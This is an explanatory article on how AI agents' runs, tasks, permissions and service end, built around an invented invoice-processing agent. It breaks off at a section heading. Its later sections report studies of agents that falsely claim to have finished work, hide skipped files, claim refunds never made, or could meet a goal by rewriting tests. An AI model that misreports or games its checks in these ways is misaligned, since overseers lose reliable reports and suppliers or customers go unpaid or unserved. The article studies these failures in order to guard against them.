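# When an AI agent's work is finished, and who decides to stop or retire it

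## What it means for an agent to end

An AI agent is an AI model that receives a task, then chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools. Organizations use agents to repair software, answer customers, compile reports and process paperwork. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to prepare a quarterly report. The agent may read customer records, query financial databases, fetch competitors' figures from the web, draw charts and email the result, though nobody listed those steps beforehand. Such work can last minutes or months, and it requires access to files, accounts and sometimes money. The work, the access and the agent itself all end eventually, though not necessarily at the same time, and people use the word "stop" for all three.

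### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can request a tool, but other software has to run it. A tool is any function that this software offers to the model, such as reading a file, running a command, searching a database, sending an email or entering a payment.

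The harness is the software around the model. It runs the model repeatedly, connects it to its tools and can halt it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes of its programming agent that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The term is used loosely, and programmers also apply it to the equipment that runs software tests. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) tries to define it by four elements a system must have while the agent is working: a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what text the model sees, and control mechanisms. At least one of those controls must work whether or not the model follows instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes when execution may stop among the things a harness determines. The means of halting an agent are therefore outside the model, in ordinary software that somebody wrote and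 configured.

A credential is a key or token that lets an agent use a system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, discusses OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing tokens that give a program access to a service. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, already uses OAuth as its main method of authorizing agents.

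An agent's credentials can be stored separately from the model. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, access tokens for many outside services stay in a vault, and a separate program fetches them when the model calls a tool. Anthropic did this for security, because an attacker who tricked a model into reading its own environment could otherwise take the tokens and use them to start new sessions. It also means that the access exists independently of any particular piece of work.

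### How the loop runs, and what halts it

Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the task, a description of the tools and the history so far. The model responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. The harness carries out the calls and adds the results to the history, from which the model produces its next response. When a response contains no tool call, the harness leaves the loop and returns the response's text as the result. A run is one continuous execution of this loop, from start to halt.

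In Anthropic's example, the model is told to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. On the first turn it asks for the tests to be run, and three fail. On the second it reads the program file and the test file. On the third it edits the program and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth it reports the fix in a sentence and requests nothing further, which ends the loop. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same pattern for another supplier's programming agent, which makes exactly one model call on each pass.

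The loop in this example ends because the model makes no further request. The harness does not compare the program with the task at that point. The passing tests are good reason to believe the model's final sentence, but the basic loop would have ended the same way if the model had written that sentence after the first turn.

A run can also end before the model judges its work complete, because the harness reaches a limit on turns or spending, an error ends the session, or a person interrupts. With a limit of two turns, the run in Anthropic's example would have stopped after reading the files but before repairing anything. A run can slightly exceed its spending cap because the harness counts the cost of each model response only after the response arrives. Without any limit, the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools, and Anthropic warns that an open-ended instruction such as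 "improve this codebase" can keep it going for a long time.

A halt does not have to be permanent. A user can resume a session with its earlier context restored, including the files the model read and the actions it took. In the hosted service, Anthropic keeps the log of events outside the harness, so if the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

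In a hypothetical case, a retailer has a backlog of 1,200 supplier invoices, and 40 new ones arrive each day. An employee in the accounts department sets up an agent to work through them, and the harness starts a run each morning. The agent reads an invoice, looks for the matching order and schedules the payment for a later date, usually its due date. If the figures disagree, it passes the query to a second agent, which writes to the supplier and waits for an answer.

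The invoice agent holds credentials for the accounting system, a shared mailbox and the payment system. It also keeps notes from one run to the next, such as that one supplier always bills freight separately. Some weeks later, the employee who set up the agent changes jobs.

### Five endings

What it means for an agent to end depends partly on what "agent" refers to. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats an agent as an execution process built around a model, so the agent ends when that process halts. Anthropic's *Define your agent* treats it as a reusable configuration (a model with its instructions and tools) that a customer creates once and uses for many sessions. Suspension and retirement apply to agents in this second sense, because only something that outlasts a single run can be taken out of service temporarily or permanently.

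Five events are worth keeping apart. A run halts when the loop stops, for whatever reason. A task is finished when the thing the organization wanted done is in fact done. A permission lapses when a credential stops working, either because it expired or because someone withdrew it. Suspension is a reversible halt, which takes the agent out of service but keeps its configuration and records. Retirement, which some organizations call decommissioning, is the permanent end of its service. In the invoice case any of them can happen without the other four:

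| Ending | How it can happen alone |
|---|---|
| The run halts | The run reaches its spending cap with 500 of the backlog invoices still to do. Every credential works, and the next run will start in the morning. |
| The task is finished | The agent deals with the last of the 1,200 backlog invoices at ten o'clock and goes straight on to the new arrivals, in the same run and with the same access. |
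| A permission lapses | The payment credential expires at noon. The agent keeps reading and matching invoices that it can no longer pay. |
| The agent is suspended | One evening, between runs, a manager pauses the schedule until an audit is over. The backlog remains, and the credentials still work. |
| The agent is retired | The retailer abandons the project between runs and closes the schedule for good. Hundreds of invoices remain, and nobody has withdrawn the credentials. |

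Anthropic's hosted service for agents distinguishes several of these events. Anthropic's *Start a session* explains that a session that reaches its budget pauses with the stop reason "budget_reached", which separates running out of money from completing the work. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, a session that completes its work becomes "idle", meaning that it waits for input. But a session can also be idle while a workflow it started is still open, and Anthropic cautions that idleness alone does not mean the work is done. The status "terminated" does not indicate success either, since it covers both sessions that hit an unrecoverable error and sessions that someone archived. An administrator therefore could not tell from these labels alone whether an agent assigned to pay invoices had paid them.

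The same service distinguishes pausing a schedule from closing it permanently. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* describes how an agent can start sessions by itself at set times. According to Anthropic's technical reference, a paused schedule still shows its upcoming runs, while an archived one shows none. Deleting a session removes its record, events and working environment but leaves the agent, its memory stores and its credential vaults in place. Other suppliers could connect these parts differently, but this design shows that the distinction between the five endings matters in practice, because a working product has to provide separate controls for them.

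A lapsed permission is perhaps the easiest event to mistake for a stop. According to Anthropic, when the harness denies a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An expired payment credential may well have a similar effect, with payments failing while the run continues.

An organization could count an agent as retired only once all its access is gone, on the grounds that an agent whose credentials still work has not really retired. But "retired" then covers both the decision and the work of carrying it out, and a manager who hears "we retired it in March" may assume that access ended in March too. If the word refers only to the decision, someone has to establish separately whether access has ended. Even if it has, payments the agent scheduled earlier may still go ahead after it stops.

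### Why a script is a poor guide

In older computing, the closest equivalent to the invoice agent is a scheduled script, a short program that a computer starts at fixed times, say to copy the day's sales figures every night. The two start in much the same way, and Anthropic's scheduled agents even use cron, the traditional notation for timing scripts. They differ in how they end, because a programmer wrote every step of the script before its first run. Anyone who can read the code can list the systems it touches and find the line where it finishes. To retire the script, an administrator takes it off the schedule and reads the code to see what else needs clearing up.

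An agent's model chooses the actions, their order and their number during the run. Kaptein and colleagues add that the same agent may take a different path through the same task each time, and they have seen paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. The invoice agent's configuration therefore shows which systems it could reach, but somebody needs the record of what it did to find out which suppliers it wrote to or which payments are waiting at the bank.

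Delegation widens the gap. A script can launch another program, but the instruction to do so is written in its code. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a lead agent that breaks a job into pieces and hands them to specialist agents, each with its own model, instructions and tools. The specialists work in parallel and remember what they have done. If the retailer halts only the invoice agent, the second agent may keep writing to suppliers about discrepancies that nobody is waiting to resolve.

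The invoice agent also has a memory, in the form of notes that accumulate and affect how it treats the next invoice. A simple script does the same thing in June as in January unless someone edits it or its inputs change. The retailer therefore has to decide what happens to the agent's notes as well as its program.

The contrast is not absolute. Scripts branch, store data and call other systems, and a large one can be hard to read. In the extreme case, an agent writes new functions for itself as it goes. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as an emerging concern, because most agents that companies use do not have unrestricted power to run code. But someone wrote the branches of a script, and can in principle go back and read them.

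### Why a departing employee is a poor guide too

An employee is a closer comparison in some respects, because employees also choose actions on the job, delegate and remember. Organizations have long experience with employees leaving. The manager knows the last working day, the personnel department tells IT, which closes the accounts, and a colleague takes over the open files.

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that this machinery depends on a life cycle of "joiners, movers, leavers" which agents do not have. Hiring a person takes weeks and produces a contract, a payroll entry and a manager. Anyone who can call the right programming interface can create an agent, often in minutes, without telling anybody. Managing an exit largely means working back through the records of the entry, so if an agent was created without records,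 nobody has a list to work from. Oswal and Cadeddu are from a company that builds controls for agents, and they argue from design, reporting no measurements across real deployments. Their argument is still plausible, and the Coalition for Secure AI makes a related point in *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), which is that traditional access management presumes long-lived human accounts, whereas agents are short-lived, update themselves and act for many users at once.

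"Short-lived" is a good description of a single run of the invoice agent, which is over within the day, but a bad one of the agent itself, because its configuration, notes and credentials can all persist for months. NIST has not settled whether an agent's identity should be tied to a single run or to the agent that persists across runs. Booth and colleagues ask whether the identifying information should be temporary, tied to a task, or fixed. NIST is still inviting comments on the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses a newer name for AI.

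Memory and delegation also work differently for agents than for employees. Employees take their knowledge with them when they leave, so a careful employer has them write it down first. The agent's notes stay in a data store, where another agent may keep using them until someone deletes them. The retailer's second agent may have had no manager except the person who set up both agents, whereas an employee's assistants usually have managers of their own.

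In the example, the employee's move is the only exit that anyone manages. If the invoice agent uses the employee's login, closing that login cuts the agent off in the middle of its work. Until then, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the employee took an action. If the agent has its own login, the exit procedure may never touch it, and the retailer is left with an agent whose ownership is unclear.

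### The decisions in order

The retailer meets its decisions in roughly the following order:

1. What must be true for the task to count as finished, given that 40 more invoices arrive every day?
2. When the agent reports that it has finished, who or what checks the report?
3. When should its access to the mailbox and the payment system end, and what makes it end?
4. How does someone stop the agent in the middle of a run, and how do they know that nothing it started is still under way?
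5. When should the retailer retire the agent for good, and what happens then to its notes, its records and the second agent?
6. Who in the company has the authority to decide each of these things after the employee has gone?
7. Which of the decisions can the supplier of the model, a regulator or a court take instead?
8. How much of the advice on all this rests on evidence, and where has nobody yet found an agreed answer?

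## Writing down what counts as finished

In the basic loop, a run ends when the model stops requesting tools, and the harness does not compare the work with the task. For that comparison, someone must first write a finishing condition, a statement of what must be true for the task to count as finished. The retailer's instruction to "clear the invoice backlog" is too vague to be one, because it leaves open which invoices belong to the backlog, what "clear" means for an invoice that matches no order, and who would agree that the job is over.

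### The parts of a finishing condition

Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends that a completion condition in Claude Code specify one measurable end state (such as a test result or a file count), how the agent should prove it has reached that state, and anything that must not change along the way. It also suggests including a limit on turns or time. A programmer watching the screen doesn't need to write down more than this, but an organization that leaves an agent alone for weeks should also write down what the agent does if the task proves impossible and who accepts the result.

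The end state should describe the result the agent must produce, such as "all tests in this folder pass," which can be checked at any moment. An instruction like "work on the failing tests" describes only the agent's activity. The agent satisfies it as soon as it starts, so it doesn't show when the work is finished. The required proof should be listed on its own line, because an agent can claim that the tests pass without having run them. Asking for the test program's output makes a false claim harder.

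Constraints matter because the agent chooses how to reach the end state. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, which covers a similar feature in OpenAI's programming agent, gives the example "Reduce p95 latency below 120 ms without regressing correctness tests." The first half means that 95 percent of requests should get a response within 120 milliseconds. A program could meet that target by returning wrong answers quickly, which the second half rules out.

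Limits on turns, time and money stop a run that never reaches its end state. Reaching a limit does not mean the task is finished, so the agent should then report what remains to be done. The agent also needs an instruction for what to do if the task is impossible. Without one, it may use up its whole budget on a task it could have reported as impossible on the first day. A named person or role should have a deadline for accepting or rejecting the work. Otherwise finished work can wait indefinitely for someone who does not know they are supposed to review it.

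### How Claude Code's /goal command works

The `/goal` command puts a finishing condition into the harness, and Anthropic documents it in enough detail to follow step by step:

1. The user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters. The condition doubles as the instruction, so Claude starts work immediately.
2. Claude works through a turn. Here a turn is the whole stretch of work up to the point where Claude would otherwise hand control back to the user, and it can include many passes through the loop.
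3. If a second agent or a background command is still running when the turn ends, Claude Code skips the check and waits. After 30 minutes a check-in falls due, in which Claude reads the output of the running work and fixes or stops anything that is stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, and later ones every two hours.
4. Once a turn ends with nothing running in the background, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model, which returns a verdict and a short reason.
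5. On "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance. On "met", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved. On "impossible", it clears the goal and records it as failed.

A goal can also end without a verdict. The user can clear it, and Claude Code clears it after certain errors that only the user can fix, such as running out of credits. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using any tool, Claude Code stops the loop but leaves the goal set. Someone who returns to find no active goal therefore has to check for the "achieved" entry before concluding that the work succeeded.

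The second model has access only to the conversation and cannot run commands or open files. "All tests in `test/auth` pass" works as a condition because Claude runs the tests and the results appear in the conversation. The second model cannot judge a condition about something Claude never displays. For a firmer check, a user can set up what Anthropic calls a Stop hook, which can run an ordinary script at the end of every turn.

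The same restriction weakens any limit written into the condition. If the user adds "or stop after 20 turns", Claude reports its progress against that clause and the evaluator judges it from the conversation. The harness's own limits on turns and spending do not depend on a model's reading of the text. The turn count also restarts from zero when the user resumes a session. Anthropic does not specify which verdict the evaluator gives when the turns run out. Since the clause is an alternative inside the condition, "met" would be a natural answer, and the record could then list the goal as achieved when Claude had only worked on it for 20 turns.

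OpenAI added its own `/goal` to Codex on 30 April 2026. Willison (2026) writes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the agent keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget, which limits how much text the model may process. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the goal text to decide what to do next and whether the task is complete. That suggests the working agent judges its own work, whereas Claude Code gives that judgment to a fresh model. In both products, what counts as finished depends mostly on how the condition is worded.

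### Combining stop conditions

A developer can also build the condition from smaller tests. Locus, Oracle's software for building agents, supplies tests that are each true or false after every pass through the loop. Oracle's *Termination* explains how to join them with "and" (`&`) and "or" (`|`). In its opening example, a run stops when the agent has both called the tool that sends a summary and reached a confidence score of at least 0.9, when it has written "DONE", or when it has made ten passes.

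A run stops more easily when its stop conditions are joined with "or" rather than "and", because meeting any one of them is enough. In Oracle's example, an agent that writes "DONE" on its first pass stops at once, even if it hasn't sent a summary, so the stricter first condition doesn't prevent an early stop.

A safety cap should be joined to the other stopping conditions with "or". If the retailer wrote "every invoice is dealt with *and* the agent has made 500 passes", an agent that could not deal with the last invoice would never stop, and one that finished early would have to keep going until pass 500. "And" also binds more tightly than "or", so "All invoices scheduled or exceptions listed and manager notified" would let the run stop as soon as all invoices are scheduled, without anyone notifying the manager. Oracle recommends parentheses wherever there is doubt.

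The individual tests can be weaker than their names suggest. `ToolCalled` becomes true when the agent calls a tool, whatever the result. A run set to stop after a call to the payment tool would stop even if the bank refused the payment. Oracle's remedy is a custom test that checks what the tool returned. Locus also records which branch ended the run, so anyone reading the log can tell a success from a run that hit its cap.

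### Task states in A2A and MCP

When the invoice agent passes a query to the second agent, "finished" becomes a status that one program reports to another. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), Google published it in April 2025 and version 1.0 was finalized on 12 March 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own states for long-running tool calls. They began as an experiment in the November 2025 specification and became an official extension in the July 2026 one, according to Vaswani's *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (2026).

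| Kind of state | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | submitted, working | working |
| Waiting | input required, authentication required | input required |
| Final | completed, failed, canceled, rejected | completed, failed, cancelled |
| Unknown | unspecified | (none) |

A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that a task cannot restart once it reaches a final state, so a correction becomes a new task that refers to the old one. Each result then belongs to exactly one request, which keeps the record clear. "Rejected" means that the agent has decided not to do the work. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* allows an agent to reject a task at the outset or later, once it has determined that it can't or won't proceed. This lets an agent report an impossible task without presenting it as an error.

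Waiting states are easy to mistake for final ones. Ghumare points out that, by default, a request to an A2A agent returns when the task reaches either kind of state. If the invoice agent treated every response as a result, it could mistake the second agent's question about freight charges for the supplier's answer. It would then move on without replying, and the task would stay in "input required".

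A task marked "completed" also may not have succeeded. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* applies this status even to tool calls that returned an error flag, and reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol's own messages. If a payment tool runs normally and responds that the account has insufficient funds, the task is "completed". The software has to check the result for the flag to learn that no payment took place.

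A2A has a stronger definition of "completed", which means that the task finished successfully. But the agent that did the work reports this status, and the client cannot see the agent's tools, memory or plan because the protocol treats the agent as opaque. The status is therefore a completion claim, an agent's own report that its task is finished. The A2A Project calls the client the real judge of whether a result is acceptable. In MCP, "cancelled" does not guarantee that work has stopped, because a server does not have to stop when a client asks it to.

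### Three kinds of task

How clearly a condition can define when work is finished depends on the task. Some tasks, such as converting a set of files or making a set of tests pass, have an end that a program can check. Others, such as writing a market report or designing a new page, end when a person judges the result good enough. Standing duties, such as answering customers or paying invoices as they arrive, have no end.

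Fewer tasks may be fully checkable than it seems. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked maintainers of open-source software to review code that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems with automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

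The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. They also could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, so METR does not present the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. The gap matters to anyone writing a finishing condition, whatever its present size. The tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted, so passing them was a measurable end state but often the wrong one to use on its own.

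A check can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* found that this can happen with tests taken from open-source projects, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. An agent that solved the problem in a different way could fail. An organization that uses an existing test to decide when an agent's work is finished ought to ask what the test was written to check.

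When a person has to judge the result of a task, the finishing condition can require that the document exists, that it covers the agreed questions, and that a named person has accepted it. If countable targets such as 3,000 words and ten sources replace that person, an agent can meet them without writing a good report. It is better to write down that a person decides, how many rounds of revision they can ask for, and what happens if they do not respond.

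A standing duty needs a review date instead of a finishing condition. On that date a named person decides whether the duty should continue, and the written instruction should state what happens if nobody decides. Anthropic already offers `/goal` for work with a verifiable end and, separately, `/loop` or a schedule for work that repeats at intervals. However, `/loop` stops either when the user stops it or when Claude decides the work is done, and the second condition poorly suits a duty that is never done. A standing duty can still contain tasks that end. The day's 40 invoices are a fixed batch, which the agent can finish every day for years.

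### Whether every task can have an end in advance

Even for tasks that are not standing duties, it can be hard to define the end before the work starts. One reason is that people often discover what they want only when they see a result. In an example from the A2A Project, a client asks for a picture of a sailboat on the ocean, receives one, and then asks for the boat to be red. The first request was clear and the agent fulfilled it, but the client did not yet know that the colour mattered.

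The other objection is that an agent may meet a condition as written but miss its purpose. If the condition is only that the tests pass, the agent can meet it by rewriting the tests. Anthropic's sample constraint, that no other test file changes, partly prevents this. But nobody can list every bad method beforehand, and the agent may find one that the person writing the condition didn't think of.

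The usual reply is to agree in stages. A2A allows this, since an agent can negotiate the scope of a task with a client by message before creating it. When the task is complete, the client reviews the result and can start another task that builds on it, or reject the new version and keep the old one. The retailer could ask for 50 invoices first. The accounts manager might learn from those that a third of the discrepancies are freight charges, and write a rule for them before releasing the remaining 1,150.

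Stages deal well with the first objection, because each new condition can reflect what was learned from the last result. They help less with the second, because an agent can take a bad shortcut as easily in a short stage as in a long one. Still, a person has a chance to notice the shortcut after 50 invoices, before it has affected 1,200. Somebody also has to be available at the end of each stage, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The A2A documentation describes a design and contains no measurements of whether staged agreement produces better results.

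An organization can nearly always define the end of a project's next stage and set a total budget for all the stages, but it cannot always define the end of the whole project. Until someone declares a stage to be the last, an open-ended project is much like a standing duty, so it should have a review date too. The working agent and its evaluator can also agree on what "done" means before a stage begins.

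### The invoice backlog, rewritten

"The queue is empty" works as a measure of "clear the invoice backlog" when no new invoices arrive. Anthropic's list of suitable goals includes a similar one, working through a labeled backlog of issues until the queue is empty. But the retailer's queue grows by 40 invoices a day, so it wouldn't stay empty.

Suppose an agent is told to work until a queue of 1,200 invoices is empty, and 40 new invoices arrive each day. If the agent handles 100 a day, the queue shrinks by 60 a day and empties after 20 days, by which time the agent has processed 2,000 invoices. If it handles only 40 a day, it never finishes. Even at the faster rate, one invoice from a supplier who does not answer letters would keep the queue from emptying. If the queue did empty one evening, the condition would be true only until the next morning's post. The instruction also gives the agent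 a reason to clear invoices improperly, such as by marking difficult ones as duplicates.

A cutoff date fixes the size of the task, and an exceptions list gives the difficult invoices somewhere to go. The retailer saves a list of the 1,200 invoice numbers on the cutoff date and writes the condition around it:

| Part | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| End state | Every invoice received by 31 March is either scheduled for payment against a matching order or on the exceptions list with a reason. |
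| Proof | The agent displays a report from the accounting system in which the two groups add up to 1,200 and no invoice appears in both. |
| What must not change | The agent does not alter orders, invoice amounts or suppliers' bank details, and deletes nothing. |
| Limits | The agent stops on 15 May or at its spending cap, whichever comes first, and reports what remains. |
| If the task proves impossible | The agent stops and explains why if it cannot read the order records, or if the exceptions list passes 150. |
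| Acceptance | The accounts manager reviews the exceptions and a sample of 50 payments, and accepts or returns the work within five working days. |

The exceptions list needs its own rules. An invoice goes on it if no order matches, or if the supplier has not answered a query within ten working days. Without a limit of 150 invoices on the list, the agent could meet the condition by moving all 1,200 onto it. The date allows some slack. If the agent works only on the saved list, it needs 12 working days at 100 invoices a day, and the last supplier queries could take ten more.

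The proof has to be something the checker can access. An evaluator like the one behind `/goal` would need the accounting report to appear in the conversation as a tool's output, since it could not look up the figures. A script could query the accounting system directly and would not depend on what the agent chose to display.

The retailer also has to choose between "scheduled" and "paid". If the condition is "paid", the task stays open until the last due date, possibly weeks after the agent has done everything it can. With "scheduled", the task can finish sooner, but payments will leave the bank afterwards, and somebody must still be able to stop a wrong one.

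The task no longer includes the 40 invoices that arrive each day. Handling them becomes a standing duty with its own instruction. The retailer sets a review date of 30 September and assigns the review to whoever holds the accounts manager's post, so that it does not lapse when an employee changes jobs.

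## Checking an agent's claim that it has finished

Suppose that in late April the invoice agent reports that it has dealt with all 1,200 invoices. This completion claim could be wrong if some invoices are neither scheduled for payment nor on the exceptions list. It could also be late if the agent finished a week earlier and has been rereading the same invoices since.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

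An agent that stops too early often leaves a confident summary and little else to judge the work by. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems in which several agents work together, found that failed runs often end without any error signal. The signs are therefore indirect: the summary may omit something the finishing condition requires, or the record may show that the agent read a lot of data but changed nothing. Stopping early harms whoever relies on the work. In the invoice case, a supplier goes unpaid and the retailer finds out from a reminder letter.

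An agent that carries on too long repeats steps, reopens settled decisions or keeps adjusting a result that already meets the condition. This wastes money on model calls and keeps the agent's access open when the retailer could have withdrawn it. It can also spoil finished work, for example by scheduling a second payment for an invoice the agent has already handled.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent systems into a taxonomy called MAST. Premature termination made up 6.2 percent of the failures, failure to recognize that the task was complete made up 12.4 percent, and repeated steps made up 15.7 percent. Agents may therefore continue too long more often than they stop too early, although they can also repeat a step in the middle of a task. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2 percent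 and incorrect verification for 9.1 percent. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often an agent stops early, and the models were from the now old generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

Newer evidence on both errors comes from agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, where researchers can compare the agent's report with the state of the world. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report only four times. Models also claimed success in episodes where they had made no progress. The researchers could not tell whether the models had misjudged the situation or were claiming success as a way to exit.

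*CodeActionBench* (2026) gave agents robot manipulation tasks and asked them to state whether they had succeeded. A system using OpenAI's Astra claimed success in 15.0 percent of its failed attempts, compared with 34.2 and 26.8 percent for two systems using Anthropic's Opus models. Some attempts ended without a claim because the agent ran out of budget first. An organization that counts claims should record these runs separately, since they don't show whether the agent would have judged its work correctly.

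### Anthropic's harness experiments

In November 2025 Anthropic described a harness for programming projects that take many sessions. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of that work, each new session began with no memory of the previous ones. Later sessions sometimes found a partly built program and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end. According to the conference AI Engineer, the harness began with an initializer that turned the user's request into lasting files, including a list of features. A later session can use such a list to compare the program with what the user asked for, instead of guessing from the amount of code whether the project is finished.

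Agents also stopped early because of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as the window filled, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety." Summarizing the earlier conversation so that the same agent could continue did not solve the problem, so the harness had to clear the window and start a new agent with written notes on the state of the work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 did not behave this way in the same harness, so the resets were no longer needed.

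Agents also confidently praised their own work when a person could see it was mediocre, an Anthropic engineer found. This happened especially in design, where no test gives a yes or no. The engineer therefore had a separate agent judge the work. The evaluator was still lenient because it was also a language model, but making it skeptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

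The harness that the engineer described in March 2026 worked as follows:

1. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
2. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed on what "done" meant.
3. The builder wrote the code and assessed it before handing it over.
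4. The evaluator used the running program as a customer would, clicking through its pages and testing the database behind them.
5. The evaluator scored the result on several criteria. If any score fell below its threshold, the stage failed and the builder received a list of faults.

For a program that lets people make video games, the agreement for the third stage alone listed 27 criteria for the level editor. Agreeing on them before any code existed kept the builder from redefining "done" to fit what it had produced.

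At first, the evaluator found real faults, decided they were unimportant and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so subtler bugs got through. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that differed from the engineer's own and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, the evaluator still missed bugs in parts of the program it had not explored thoroughly.

The engineer also gave the game-maker request to a single agent with no evaluator. Its program looked reasonable, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much, but it produced a game the engineer could play. This was one comparison, judged by the person who built the harness, so it illustrates the value of an evaluator but does not measure it.

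With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the stages and ran the evaluator only after the builder had finished. A music production program took about four hours and $124 to build. The builder still left gaps, and the evaluator caught several, including a record button that switched on and off without capturing any sound. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't do a task reliably alone. An organization should therefore retest its checks whenever it changes models, and remove any it no longer needs.

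### How often completion claims are false

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' claims to have completed long but feasible tasks. They asked agents to review sets of files in five settings, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files fit within every model's context window. The researchers then compared each agent's report with the record of what it had opened, counting a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

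Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs across twelve models. The agent's report was misleading in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs. In about half of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in a further quarter it did not mention the missed files. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

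The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for runs that covered every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but anyone who read those reports would know the review was incomplete.

In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required the agents to use helper agents. More runs covered every file, but delegation did not make the reports more honest. When reviews remained incomplete, the agents still failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model.

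Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward work that only looks finished, because the graders used in training cannot always tell it from finished work. They did not test this explanation. They deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior, and refined them mainly against Claude Opus. Their results show that the problem exists in current models, but an organization cannot assume the same rates hold for its own work.

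Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which agents changed bookings, processed returns or fixed phone problems. A program compared the final database with the correct result. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those, about 36 percent, they claimed to have done something they had not, such as issuing a refund.

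False claims made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in retail, but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Advani treats the link between this check and the lower share as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only such setting and had just 15 false claims. If the hypothesis is correct, letting the affected person check the result could prevent many false claims with little effort.

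An organization deciding whether to trust an agent's claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false, not what share of failures came with one. Advani's data include 8,146 successful conversations, and if all of them ended with a claim of success, about 7 percent of the claims were false. In the file reviews, 63 percent of the reports that disclosed no gap came from incomplete runs. Because the rate varies so much, each organization has to measure it on its own tasks.

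### Why a second model can miss a false claim

Advani also asked five models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks. He scored each judge by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge scored above 0.65 under any set of instructions, even with the full specification of the correct result.

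The judges treated confident closing language, which is common in false successes, as evidence that the work was done. A simple statistical program that learned word patterns from labeled conversations did better. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of conversations, the program caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. But half of the program's alarms were false, and it lost much of its accuracy when it was switched from airline to retail conversations. Advani recommends using it to choose which cases a person should look at, not to decide them.

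The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better. But the judges could read only a record of the work, and the evaluator behind `/goal` has the same limit. Anthropic's evaluator could operate the finished program, so it could discover that a button did nothing. An organization that uses a second model to check an agent's work should give it a way to examine the result, such as read-only access to the accounting system, before paying for a stronger model.

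Agreement among several agents is also weak evidence that work is finished. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents sometimes settled on an answer too soon or ignored a correction from another agent.

### How the definition of success changes the result

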